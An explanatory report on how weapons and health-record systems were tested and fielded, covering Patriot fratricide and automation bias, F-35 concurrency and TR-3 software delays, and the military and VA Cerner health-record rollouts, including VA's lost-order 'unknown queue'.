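Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It is especially dangerous when an operator has little to do for hours and then must judge an alarm quickly. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Patriot followed rules written by programmers, but operators can develop the same bias with learned models, including those used in AI-assisted targeting.

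The Tornado case is the stronger evidence that over-reliance contributed to the shootdowns. The British board and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. The Army's own investigators criticized the training as "rote drills" that left little room for judgment. Hawley had some stake in the conclusion because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but the British board and the Defense Science Board did not. All three reviews came after the event, and none could measure how often a more skeptical crew would have held its fire.

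Over-reliance on the software explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The launchers were on standby because commanders no longer trusted the software to fire freely. The officer who ordered them to ready status either did not know or did not remember that this would let the batteries fire automatically. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crew had acted as the Army had trained it to. Clear mode displays and unambiguous orders might have done more to prevent this shootdown than another warning against over-reliance.

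Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much in either case, given how little time and information they had. He places more blame on a development process that involved operators only near the end, when design changes were expensive. That criticism fits the test record, but the British finding that a short wait would probably have saved the Tornado suggests that better training could also have helped.

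### The missiles that Patriots stopped

The batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight confirmed intercepts and one probable, and called the missile defense "a substantial success." *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists all nine as intercepts.

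Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information was less impressed by the Patriots' performance. In a study described in *Patriots hold your applause* (2003), she argued that the Iraqi missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that the Patriots failed to stop Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but thought their short range made the task harder, as did the need to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

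Combat also produced one favorable result that testing had not. Before the war, the newest Patriot interceptor had failed to demonstrate firing two missiles in quick succession at one target, the normal method against ballistic missiles. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, the operational test office's summary for 2003, reports that developers corrected a software fault and crews then used the method successfully against two Iraqi missiles.

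Restricting automation has its own dangers. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came after the order. He still favors a high degree of automation against a mass attack, because crews could not approve every shot fast enough.

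### Testing crews and software together

If the software raised nine true alarms and eight false ones over a war like the one in 2003, a crew that approved all of them would stop nine missiles and shoot at eight friendly aircraft. A more careful crew might reject six of the false alarms but take so long over its checks that one real missile gets through. Avoiding six mistaken shots may not be worth missing one missile, since the one that got through at Dhahran killed 28 people. Officials can weigh this trade only if testers have measured both how many false alarms crews reject and how many real missiles they still stop in time.

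A crew's score also depends on the mix of real and false alarms in the test. If testers present 45 real missiles and 5 false alarms, a crew that approves every engagement makes the right decision 90 percent of the time. With 9 real missiles and 8 false alarms, the same crew is right only 53 percent of the time. The test therefore needs heavy friendly traffic and enough staged false alarms to show whether crews can recognize them.

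For the Patriot, testers would have had to include aircraft whose identification equipment was not responding, batteries with missing codes or broken communications, and several radars operating close together. They would also have needed crews with ordinary training, some at the end of a long, quiet shift, and orders passed between headquarters and batteries in different firing modes. Running the equipment for days would have covered the fault at Dhahran. Any situation left untested could then have become a limit in the conditions of use, which every acceptance criterion should include.

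The Army made some of the changes the investigators wanted. It improved communications, taught crews to question the software's classifications, and added a Weapon Safe setting, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system fires. American forces have still made similar mistakes with other equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 (The War Zone, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*).

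In the mid-2000s, an Army test of revised Patriot software, Post-Deployment Build 6, showed that simulated battles could expose the problem before anyone died. The soldiers' unit in the test had completed its training events without reaching the required performance, and its crews shot down friendly aircraft in the simulation in circumstances like those of 2003. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units nevertheless included little about these problems.

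## The F-35: buying aircraft before the software was tested

The Army had received 64 Sergeant York guns when Weinberger canceled the program. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 990 aircraft to the United States and its allies. With so many in service, canceling the program over a bad test result was no longer realistic. The military would have to repair or work around any faults the testers found.

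The F-35 is a single-seat stealth fighter with three versions. The Air Force's F-35A uses ordinary runways, the Marine Corps' F-35B can land vertically, and the Navy's F-35C flies from carriers. The Pentagon started the program in 2001 and plans to buy 2,470 aircraft. Pilots depend on the software to run the radar and other sensors, combine the sensor data, and aim the weapons.

### Twelve years of overlap

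F-35 production started in 2006, while development of the aircraft's original capabilities continued until 2018, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Program officials told GAO that this overlap was deliberate.

The argument for it resembled the Army's argument for the Sergeant York. The services had aging aircraft to replace, and waiting for a finished design would have meant flying the old ones for longer. Seven partner countries contributed to development, and companies there made parts, so they also stood to gain from a factory that started early and ran steadily. A manufacturer also gets better at building an aircraft by building it. Lockheed cut the time it spent on scrap, rework and repair by 47 percent between 2016 and 2023, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the operational test office's entry for fiscal 2024. (The US fiscal year ends in September.)

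The cost of concurrency depends on how many aircraft have been built when testers find a fault. Suppose a fault costs $1 million to repair on a finished aircraft but $100,000 to correct on the production line. If testers find it after 50 deliveries, correcting 649 aircraft costs 50 × $1 million + 599 × $100,000, or about $110 million. If they find it after all 649 deliveries, the cost is $649 million.

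Lockheed may ask to deliver an F-35 that does not fully meet its contract, and since 2018 the average aircraft has arrived with about 40 departures from the contract's requirements. Some involve parts that cracked, corroded or wore out too early in tests simulating long use. Of 830 distinct departures, 475 were still unresolved in March 2025, some after 15 years. GAO found that the program had no comprehensive way to track how long the repairs would take or what they would cost.

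The estimated cost of acquiring the fleet rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012 and $485 billion in 2023. GAO considers concurrency and a lack of adequate knowledge major causes of the earlier growth. The more recent increases came largely from additions to a later upgrade, so building too early does not explain the whole rise.

An early commitment can become expensive even without a recall, as happened with the F-35's engine. In 2008, two years after production began, Lockheed discovered that the aircraft's cooling system would need more air pressure from the engine than planned. It asked for a design change in 2013, but program officials decided it was too late because they had already completed the engine's design and verification. They instead accepted more engine wear, which added $38 billion to the program's estimated lifetime cost, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike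 Fighter* (2024).

### Ready for use with partial software

Each service decides for itself when a new weapon has reached "initial operational capability", meaning that its units can begin using the weapon in operations. The Marine Corps declared this for the F-35B in 2015, the Air Force for the F-35A in 2016 and the Navy for the F-35C in 2019.

The program released the aircraft's capabilities in packages called blocks. The Marines declared their F-35s operational with Block 2B and the Air Force with Block 3i, both earlier than Block 3F, the last package in the original program. Only the Navy waited for Block 3F, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023. The Pentagon canceled a planned formal operational evaluation of Block 2B, leaving the Marines with their own fielding reports and a set of smaller test events.

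The formal operational test of the F-35 began in 2018 and ended in 2023. The Marines and the Air Force declared their aircraft ready before the test started, and the Navy did so while it was under way. This was legal because the statute requires the test before full-rate production rather than before first use.

An aircraft with partial software can still be useful if commanders know which missions it can fly and keep it to those. Early use also reveals faults that a test range would not. But the question of whether to use the F-35 in operations arose eight years before the formal test ended.

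### A test that needed a simulator

Testers flew 89 mission trials and carried out 75 live weapon events in the open air. American ranges did not have some of the modern air defenses and aircraft that the F-35 might face, so testing against those threats required the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River, Maryland. Pilots there sit in cockpits and fly against simulated enemies. The simulator runs the F-35's own mission software alongside models of weapons and threats.

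A simulator's results can look convincing and still be wrong. If a simulated enemy missile turns more slowly than the real one, pilots will survive simulated battles that they would lose in real combat. Engineers therefore have to verify that the simulator follows its design and validate it by comparing its results with data from real flights. Officials then accredit it, which means they formally accept it for a particular purpose.

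This took years longer than planned. Testers completed the last open-air missile trial in June 2021 but could not begin the simulator trials until September 2023. Officials accredited the simulator "with limitations" on September 1, when it had 65 known deficiencies. DOT&E reviewed the measures for dealing with them, judged that the test would be adequate and approved it. Pilots flew all 64 trials that month: 31 combined attacks on aircraft, air defenses and ground targets, 22 defenses against cruise missiles and 11 defenses against aircraft.

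By then the software being tested was old. The simulator represented version 30R02, which testers had flown in 2018 and 2019, but the services had been using 30R07 since May 2022. Testers flew the newer versions, but the simulator was not configured for them. The most demanding part of the formal test therefore covered software that many units had already replaced.

Aircraft availability also limited the test. For one set of 20 open-air trials (24 were originally planned), testers intended to fly two formations, each with four aircraft of the same version. In 13 trials they had to fly with three aircraft in a formation or mix versions, mostly because aircraft were awaiting repairs or parts, according to DOT&E (2024).

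The operational test office now advises planning for 12 test aircraft to have 8 available for most missions. If each aircraft is ready two-thirds of the time, independently of the others, a team with 12 aircraft can fly 8 on about 63 percent of days, compared with about 4 percent for a team with only 8.

### Full-rate approval in March 2024

The operational test office completed its report in February 2024, and the Pentagon announced full-rate production on March 12. The trade publication Defense Daily noted that the aircraft had entered service nine years earlier. In testimony to Congress, the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024), which manages the program for the Pentagon, called March 2024 one of the most significant months in the aircraft's acquisition history.

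The approval changed little at the factory, where production had been at or near the full rate for several years. Lockheed had delivered more than 990 aircraft by then, including about 650 to the US services, or 26 percent of the number the services planned to buy. Lockheed was also building and storing aircraft it had not yet delivered, so the number on order was higher.

GAO describes full-rate production as the point when a program "has demonstrated an acceptable level of performance and reliability." In fiscal 2023, the F-35A met two of its three reliability requirements, the F-35B met one and the F-35C met none. As of February 2024, no version met the requirements for how quickly crews should be able to repair it.

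Those figures also leave out many software failures, which makes a reliability requirement much easier to meet. When a mission system becomes unstable, a pilot may have to restart it in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance database cannot record restarts automatically, and pilots have historically underreported them. DOT&E found that only the contractor's tools could identify these restarts.

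The test office classified its conclusions. In April 2024 its Director, Schmidt (2024), told a House subcommittee that the testing had been adequate to evaluate the aircraft, but did not say whether the aircraft had proved effective. Schmidt was recused from answering questions about Lockheed products and offered written answers from the office instead.

POGO later obtained a redacted copy. Its *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* quoted findings that the gun could not hit its targets and that every F-35A test flight used an aircraft whose stealth did not meet the standard. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) also described "guns that don't shoot straight." News reports in March 2024 had called the gun effective. POGO suspected that a software update had improved the aiming data without fixing the gun's physical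 faults.

According to POGO, the staff of some members of the armed services committees had still not seen any version of the report in October, seven months after the approval. POGO proposed adding a waiting period between the report and the decision, and making the report's conclusions unclassified. The Pentagon has good reason to hide which air defenses can defeat the F-35, but an enemy would learn little from a one-line conclusion on whether the aircraft is effective and suitable. Without that conclusion, members of Congress cannot argue publicly about whether the decision was right.

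### Accepting aircraft without combat functions

While officials were preparing the full-rate decision, the services were refusing to accept new aircraft because of Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). This $1.9 billion upgrade replaces older equipment called TR-2 and gives the F-35 a new main computer, more memory and a new cockpit display. The services need TR-3 for many of the capabilities in Block 4, the program's large set of planned improvements.

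Test pilots first flew the TR-3 upgrade in January 2023, six months before Lockheed was due to deliver the first aircraft equipped with it. By the end of September, they had completed 32 of 205 planned baseline test flights. The initial software was only supposed to reproduce functions that already worked on TR-2, but the computer sometimes failed to start, and some pilots had to restart their radar and electronic warfare systems in midair.

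Lockheed kept building aircraft, but it was so short of the new computers that it moved eight sets of TR-3 equipment from one aircraft to the next along the assembly line, removing each set before the aircraft was finished. It then parked the aircraft. The Defense Department did not let GAO publish how many were parked, but The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026) put the number at up to 110. A storm or fire at one site could have damaged many of them at once, and the government would have borne much of the loss.

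The services refused to accept TR-3 aircraft for a year, then agreed with the program office and Lockheed in July 2024 to take them with a reduced version of the software. To make the software more stable, developers had disabled combat functions that pilots already had on TR-2 aircraft. The Air Force accepted the first two aircraft that month, with an interim test version that allowed pilots to use them for training. Losey (2024) reported in *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects* that General James Hecker, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe, warned against thinking that the TR-3 problems were over.

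The program withheld about $5 million of the price of each aircraft. It would release the money in parts as Lockheed met conditions such as showing that the weapons worked. By May 2025 the program had accepted 174 of these aircraft, so it was holding back up to $870 million. The amount withheld per aircraft was modest, at about 3 percent of the average procurement cost. GAO's figures imply that this average is about $159 million over the whole program, including future inflation.

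DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), reports that the US services had received 158 TR-3 aircraft by the end of September 2025. These made up almost a fifth of the 812 F-35s delivered to the services, and none was combat-capable. GAO's larger count for an earlier date probably includes aircraft for other countries.

The agreement sensibly separated accepting delivery from approving use in combat. Aircraft without working weapons can train pilots, and moving them to bases reduces the risk of losing many at once. But refusing delivery gets harder the longer a buyer lets the seller keep building. The services had originally insisted on stable, complete software, and they lowered that standard as Lockheed ran out of parking space.

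The agreement also left open when the aircraft would be ready to fight. In its fiscal 2024 entry, DOT&E reported that nobody knew the limits of the aircraft's combat capability or when they would get the TR-2 functions they lacked. The program has since judged the first two TR-3 software versions, 40R01 and 40R02, unsuitable for operational testing. Testers now expect to start with the third, 40R03. Lockheed planned to begin delivering combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late.

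### Thirteen versions of one update

TR-2 aircraft, which still make up most of the fleet, had software problems of their own. In 2018 the program adopted a faster development process that was supposed to deliver new capabilities and corrections every six months. The test office later compared the last three updates:

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Versions needed | 7 | 8 | at least 13 |
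| First developmental test flight | August 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | none by September 2025 |
| All planned capabilities included | yes | no | no |

Operational testers stopped testing 30R08 in February 2024 because of serious deficiencies and unstable software. They resumed limited testing that October but did not begin the full mission tests until September 2025. The services received no new combat capability in fiscal 2025.

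That year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports against 30R08, six of them in Category I, the most severe. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. The office had made the same criticism a year earlier, after testers reported four Category I deficiencies in three months.

The failure of an old function in operational testing strongly suggests either that developers did not repeat earlier tests or that their laboratory could not reproduce what happens in flight. Developers may never have seen a new function work under realistic conditions, but for an old one they already have a test that it passed and a result to compare with. If they repeat that test after each change, they should notice a failure before a pilot does.

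Repeating the tests is a big job because functions on an aircraft share computers, memory and sensor data. A change to the radar software might delay a message that the weapons software needs. With 50 functions, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs that could interfere with each other, not counting the effects of weather, weapons or other aircraft.

The more new faults laboratory testing misses, the more versions the software needs. Suppose the first version has 40 faults and developers repair every known fault in each new version. If every ten repairs introduce one new fault that laboratory testing misses, the second version has 4 faults and the third has 0.4 on average. If every ten repairs introduce seven such faults, the number falls from 40 to 28 to about 20, and does not drop below one until the twelfth version. The F-35's real rates are not public, but better regression testing would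 reduce them by catching new faults before the next version flies.

The list of versions is long for other reasons too. Developers were also working on TR-3, and the test office concluded that the program could not do both jobs at once. Most of the developmental test aircraft had already received TR-3 equipment, so operational testers flew early versions of 30R08 to help the developers. Their job included finding faults in unfinished software, so the 17 reports do not mean that ordinary squadrons had those 17 faults.

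Some regressions still reached the squadrons. In the redacted February 2024 report, DOT&E found that updates had often destabilized functions the services were already using. The program had planned to rely more on simulation and less on flight tests, but it made no significant additions to its simulators, so developers repeatedly flew the software, fixed it and flew it again. DOT&E concluded that trying to deliver software every six months had delayed new capabilities compared with the original schedule. The program moved to a twelve-month cycle for 30R08 but did not meet that schedule either.

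### The case for keeping the line running

The Pentagon has good reasons not to stop production every time a test goes badly. Stopping is expensive once a program has thousands of workers and suppliers. Some suppliers might leave, and restarting the line could take longer than fixing the software. A pause would also delay aircraft for the nineteen other countries that are partners or customers. And the F-35's original requirements date from 2000, and U.S. adversaries have improved their weapons since then.

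The best argument for installing TR-3 early is that TR-2 is becoming obsolete. The program does not plan to put future Block 4 capabilities on TR-2 aircraft, so every additional aircraft with the old computer would need new equipment to get them. An aircraft that already has TR-3 may need only finished software. On this view, the services accepted a temporary loss of capability to avoid paying more for conversions later.

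Lockheed told Defense One (2025) that it had completed all the hardware and software configurations that "support the TR-3 contract", including testing. That could be true even though the US services had no combat-capable TR-3 aircraft, if the contract does not require aircraft to be combat-capable at delivery. Similarly, the Sergeant York could have met its specifications and still failed to protect an army.

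GAO argues that the program should match production to what the contractor can deliver, but it does not propose stopping production. Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days. The program needed 153 a year and still planned to increase production. GAO found that planning for high production rates before TR-3 was ready was one reason the services had to accept aircraft that could not fight. It acknowledged that contracting for fewer aircraft could raise costs, but said that doing so might also free money for more urgent needs.

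The auditors also criticized the fees the program paid to encourage prompt delivery. Contractors had received hundreds of millions of dollars in these fees, but Lockheed could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee. GAO recommended changing the fees, assessing Lockheed's capacity, and making more use of digital models to test designs before building them. The Defense Department agreed with four of GAO's six recommendations and partly agreed with the other two.

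GAO's argument is stronger, at least for TR-3. The program could have kept building aircraft with TR-2 equipment until the new computer had flown for more than six months, if suppliers could still make the older parts. The services would have paid for more conversions later, but their new aircraft would have been able to fight in the meantime. If the older parts were no longer available, slower production would at least have left fewer aircraft waiting for software.

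### The fleet in 2026

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (June 2026) reports that US F-35s could perform all their missions 38 percent of the time in fiscal 2021 and 25 percent in fiscal 2025. The share of time they could perform at least one mission fell from 67 to 44 percent. Air Force officials attributed the decline in 2025 partly to accepting new aircraft that were not mission-capable because of software delays. They also blamed scarce parts and work to find and repair corrosion.

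The delivery figures allow a rough check on the software explanation. During fiscal 2025, the US fleet grew from 695 aircraft to 812, and the number with TR-3 rose from 41 to 158, so on average about 13 percent of the fleet had the reduced software. If none of those aircraft could perform every mission and the rest matched the fleet's 2023 full-mission rate of 30 percent, the overall rate would have been about 26 percent. The new aircraft could therefore explain most of the fall since 2023, but not the earlier fall from 38 percent.

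The program office blames the longer decline on years of buying aircraft before paying for enough spare parts and repair capacity. It wants an extra $13.7 billion through 2031 to correct this. Maintenance has also been harder because the fleet includes several versions of the aircraft, each needing different parts and procedures.

Douglas Birkey of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* that the F-35 "delivered in combat like none other." He credited good supplies of parts, experienced maintainers and the priority that commanders gave to those aircraft. This record is evidence that an F-35 with finished software and strong support can do its job, but it doesn't show that new aircraft delivered without their combat functions can.

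The military is meanwhile converting older aircraft. In June 2026, a Navy depot in North Carolina delivered its first F-35Bs upgraded from TR-2 to TR-3 equipment (Satam 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*). That month, fewer than 30 percent of Britain's F-35Bs had the configuration needed for Block 4 (Thomas 2026, *Snapshot*). Testers are still preparing the simulator for 30R08, the update the services had expected in March 2023, and do not expect formal accreditation until fiscal 2027.

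## One health-record system in two departments: military hospitals and veterans' hospitals

The Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) chose the same commercial software to replace their old electronic health record systems. Cerner, which Oracle bought in June 2022, made the software. Doctors use such a system to read a patient's history, order scans and prescribe drugs, so a fault in it can delay almost any kind of care.

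The operational test office oversaw testing of the Defense Department's version, MHS GENESIS, and reported on it publicly. VA had no equivalent outside tester, so comparing the two rollouts gives a rough idea of what independent testing contributes.

Both departments could also field the system in stages, which is difficult with a fighter aircraft. They could introduce it at one hospital, see how it worked, and only then decide whether to continue. This confines any damage to one hospital, provided that someone measures the results and someone is willing to delay the rollout at the next one.

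### The test at the first military hospitals

The Pentagon planned to give its health-record system, MHS GENESIS, to 250,000 staff caring for 9.6 million people. The rollout began in 2017 with four sites in Washington State. The clinic at Fairchild Air Force Base started using the system early that year. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a laboratory assessment that testers ran afterward, in May and June.

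The operational test then ran from September to December at Fairchild and two naval sites, a clinic at Oak Harbor and a hospital at Bremerton. According to DOT&E's *Military Healthcare System (MHS) GENESIS Initial Operational Test and Evaluation (IOT&E) Report* (2018), staff kept treating real patients while testers watched the staff or recorded their screens. Patient privacy limited direct observation, so the testers also asked staff in interviews whether each task had succeeded.

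The test plan divided hospital work into 241 tasks, such as admitting a patient or managing vaccine records, and testers evaluated 197 of them. A task passed if at least 90 percent of attempts succeeded and nobody reported a serious fault. Only 110 of the 197 tasks passed, or 56 percent. Staff may have succeeded in much more than 56 percent of their attempts, because a task could fail even when most attempts at it succeeded.

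The results varied a lot between areas of work:

| Area | Tasks tested | Tasks passed | Serious incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 13 | 2 | 12 |
| Immunization | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Tasks common to most users | 29 | 9 | 78 |
| Pharmacy | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| General patient services | 22 | 19 | 1 |

Staff filed 208 incident reports. Testers and users together classed 53 as critical, meaning staff could not perform an essential task, and 103 as major. Pharmacies that used to fill a prescription in 15 to 20 minutes now took 45 or more. Some referrals did not go through, so staff called to check whether they had arrived.

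Users gave the system an average usability score of 37 out of 100, below the 70 usually considered acceptable. The score had fallen by about five points since each site opened, although people normally find software easier with practice.

DOT&E concluded in April 2018 that MHS GENESIS was neither effective nor suitable. It left survivability undecided because security testing was still under way. It advised the Under Secretary responsible for acquisition to delay further fielding until testers had finished at the fourth site, Madigan Army Medical Center, and the program office had corrected the remaining faults.

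The three sites had no inpatient wards or emergency departments, so the system had failed in the easier settings. Madigan, the largest of the four sites, had both, but it had started using the system in fall 2017, before the test at Bremerton. The Pentagon was therefore using the system at all four sites before it had a verdict on any of them.

### The pause and the retests

In December 2017 the program office, with DOT&E's agreement, postponed the test at Madigan to fix the problems found at the first three sites. When the report came out, the Defense Department, Cerner and the main contractor, Leidos, responded in a call with reporters, according to Sullivan's *DoD responds to report calling Cerner EHR 'not operationally suitable'*. The next hospitals, in California and Idaho, did not start using the system until September 2019.

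Testers went to four of those hospitals in 2020, and users completed 78 percent of the measures, up from 56 percent. The increase probably reflects real improvement, though the hospitals were also different. DOT&E judged the system effective for basic work in conventional clinics but not for certain specialty clinics and business functions. It also reported that the system was still not suitable, and Congress ordered a further assessment of training and of how the department prepared staff for the change.

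The Pentagon continued the rollout and completed it in March 2024. The test office had helped secure a pause of nearly two years and a second measurement to compare with the first, but it had not persuaded the Pentagon to wait until testers considered the system suitable.

### What VA tested before Spokane

VA treats about 9 million patients. Its old system, VistA, is more than 30 years old, and VA had abandoned three attempts to modernize it since 2001. VA signed its contract with Cerner in May 2018, within weeks of DOT&E's verdict on the military version, and chose the medical center in Spokane, Washington, as its first site.

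The acceptance criterion in VA's test plan required staff to close every critical finding, meaning a fault that could make the system fail. Staff also had to close every high-severity finding or give users an acceptable workaround. GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2021) reports that 17 critical and 361 high-severity findings were still open in late September 2020. On October 22, GAO advised VA to delay the opening until it had dealt with them.

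VA began using the system at Spokane two days later. By then VA had closed all 17 critical findings and 306 others. Of the 55 still open, 47 had workarounds that users had accepted, seven concerned functions planned for later sites, and one had a solution pending. GAO agreed that VA had done what it recommended.

VA met its criterion, at least according to its own data. It had closed 323 findings in about four weeks, or nearly a dozen a day, which left little time for regression testing. The criterion also covered only the faults that testers had already found, whereas the military's operational test had measured whether ordinary staff could care for patients with the system.

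### Orders that never arrived

Four days after the opening, patients at Spokane were asking about scans that nobody had scheduled, so a radiology technician reported missing orders. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders.

VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), the department's internal watchdog, traced the cause in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022). A doctor placing an order had to choose a location from a drop-down list. Cerner had linked each type of order to certain locations, but the list also included locations with no such link. If the doctor chose one of those, the screen showed that the order had succeeded, but the software put it in an "unknown queue" that hospital staff did not know about and could not open.

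By June 2021 more than 11,000 orders had gone there, including 8,531 for radiology. VA's clinicians reviewed 1,286 events and found that 149 had harmed patients, two of them seriously, 52 moderately and 95 slightly. In one serious case, a doctor ordered follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. The veteran later called a crisis line while holding a razor and had to be hospitalized.

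Cerner's customers had discussed problems with the queue on the company's help forum since 2014. VA OIG found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about it before Spokane opened. The company later produced a document asserting that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader denied any knowledge of it to investigators.

The repairs were slow. Cerner removed the unlinked locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. In June 2022 the head of VA's program office said the queue held an average of 28 orders, but investigators who checked that morning found 522.

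VA's Deputy Secretary disputed much of this, blaming most unfilled orders on human error, arguing that the radiology orders should not count, and asking how many orders went unfilled under VistA. The comparison was reasonable in principle, since every hospital loses some orders and a harm count without a baseline can't show whether care got worse overall. But VistA rejected invalid orders and warned the doctor, so this fault was new.

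In a separate inspection at Spokane, VA OIG also found that transferring old records had produced inaccurate medication lists and that the new system had wrongly discontinued some drugs.

### Who could have stopped it

Unless Congress withheld money, only VA's own leaders could have stopped the opening at Spokane. GAO could recommend a delay but not impose one. When GAO repeated its advice about later sites in February 2021, VA agreed "in principle" but said it did not plan to stop the launch, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The Inspector General mostly investigates after something has gone wrong.

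The military's test office also could only recommend a delay, but it sent its findings directly to Congress. At VA, a patient safety team visited Spokane in May 2021 and identified 60 safety concerns. Late that year, VA's health administration told senior leaders that patients had been harmed. The Deputy Secretary did not mention patient harm in testimony to Congress that November. In April 2022, the head of the program office told Congress there was no evidence that the system had harmed any patients.

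VA OIG published its findings in July 2022, almost 21 months after the opening. DOT&E's report on the military version appeared more than a year after Fairchild started using the system, but it covered the whole system and came before the Pentagon moved beyond the first four sites.

VA did stop the rollout voluntarily, though only briefly at first. In March 2021, Secretary Denis McDonough ordered a strategic review after a month of looking into reports of problems, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Veterans Affairs chief orders probe into health records system*. VA then opened four more sites between March and June 2022, while orders were still ending up in the queue.

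### The halt of 2023 and the restart of 2026

In April 2023 VA halted the rollout because veterans and clinicians at the five sites were still reporting that the system was not meeting expectations. Users told auditors that their training had been inadequate and that the system had lowered morale and increased burnout, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2023). The one exception to the halt was a North Chicago hospital that VA runs jointly with the military, where the system went live in March 2024.

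VA resumed deployment in 2026 with four medical centers in Michigan and reached 13 in six months. The first six sites had taken more than three years. Will (2026) reported in *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* that Secretary Doug Collins credited the faster pace partly to using a standard configuration for about 90 percent of the product.

The new sites appear to have started better than Spokane did. GAO verified that VA had opened several of them without critical or high-severity issues (Harris, 2026, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*). In November 2026, VA officials told auditors that the Michigan centers were generally meeting their performance targets, which the officials took to mean that the centers could serve veterans as well as before. The GAO report also notes that VA had not finished its survey of user satisfaction. GAO had not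 checked whether the targets measured the right things or whether the data were reliable (EconoTimes, 2026, *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps*).

Collins said that month that the last two sites, in Anchorage and Cleveland, "had no problems at all," but they had been open for ten weeks at most. After the same length of time, Spokane had a known problem with lost orders, but no harmed patients had yet been counted there. Democratic lawmakers complained that VA had accelerated the rollout without a record of success or an assessment of whether its staff and infrastructure could cope. A former Oracle employee also alleged that the company had laid them off for warning supervisors about poor training and unresolved clinical problems (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*).

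An independent operational assessment could help settle the argument. VA planned one but dropped it. GAO asked VA in 2023 to reinstate the plan, and VA agreed, but Harris testified in September 2026 that VA had still not done so.

### What a working hospital reveals

The unknown queue is a weaker argument for testing on live sites than it seems, because testers could have found it in a laboratory. Suppose a hospital has 300 types of order and 50 locations. A program that tried one combination per second would get through all 15,000 in just over four hours. It would have to check that each order reached the right department, because the doctor's screen would show an order as successful even if it had gone to the unknown queue.

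That sort of mistake is easier to notice at a live site, where real patients ask what happened to their scans. In a laboratory, where the patients are invented, testers can catch the mistake by following each order to its destination, but only if they suspect that the screen might be wrong.

Other faults are much harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Testers observed seven outages in five weeks at the military sites, and they attributed one at Fairchild and Oak Harbor to the opening at Bremerton. A laboratory test of one hospital would not have shown this, and it could not have shown that users would like the system less after weeks of practice or would invent undocumented workarounds. Some staff could reach the functions they needed only by taking on user roles that did not match their jobs, which gave them access to information they should not have seen.

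Problems found at a first site can also be warnings for other sites. In 2018, DOT&E noted that the military's drop-down lists included options from every hospital, with inconsistent names, and that users struggled to find the right one. Its concern was printers and appointments, not lost orders, but two years later VA's doctors were choosing from a badly designed list of locations.

### The limits of the comparison

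Military users considered most of the critical faults potential risks to patients, but DOT&E's report has no count of patients harmed. VA has a count because its own clinicians looked for cases of harm. The evidence therefore can't show which version was safer, and it doesn't support a simple contrast between success in the military with a tester and harm to patients at VA without one.

The software also differed because Cerner did not activate the unknown queue in the federal version until May 2020. The military's testers therefore could not have found it in 2017. VA OIG passed its findings to the Defense Department's Inspector General so that office could check whether military patients faced the same risk.

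The departments also differed in other ways. Veterans generally need more care than the rest of the population. VA's staff were giving up a system VA had adapted to its own work over decades, while the military was replacing several separate ones. A hospital commander may also find it easier to impose a new routine than a civilian manager does. Any of these differences could explain why VA's rollout went worse, and a comparison of only two departments cannot separate them from the effect of the test office.

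The comparison is better evidence of what each department knew and disclosed than of how testing affected outcomes. At the military sites, testers set the criteria for passing in advance and published failures that embarrassed the program. VA had much of the same kind of information by late 2021, but its leaders did not fully report it to Congress.

### Deciding after the first site

Staged fielding raises an ethical problem, because patients at the first hospital bear risks so that later patients can avoid them. Most do not know they are part of a test. A department can reduce those risks by tracing dummy orders through the hospital's own configuration before the system goes live, and by scheduling fewer appointments in the first weeks so that staff can check that real orders arrive. It can also keep the old system ready in case it has to switch back.

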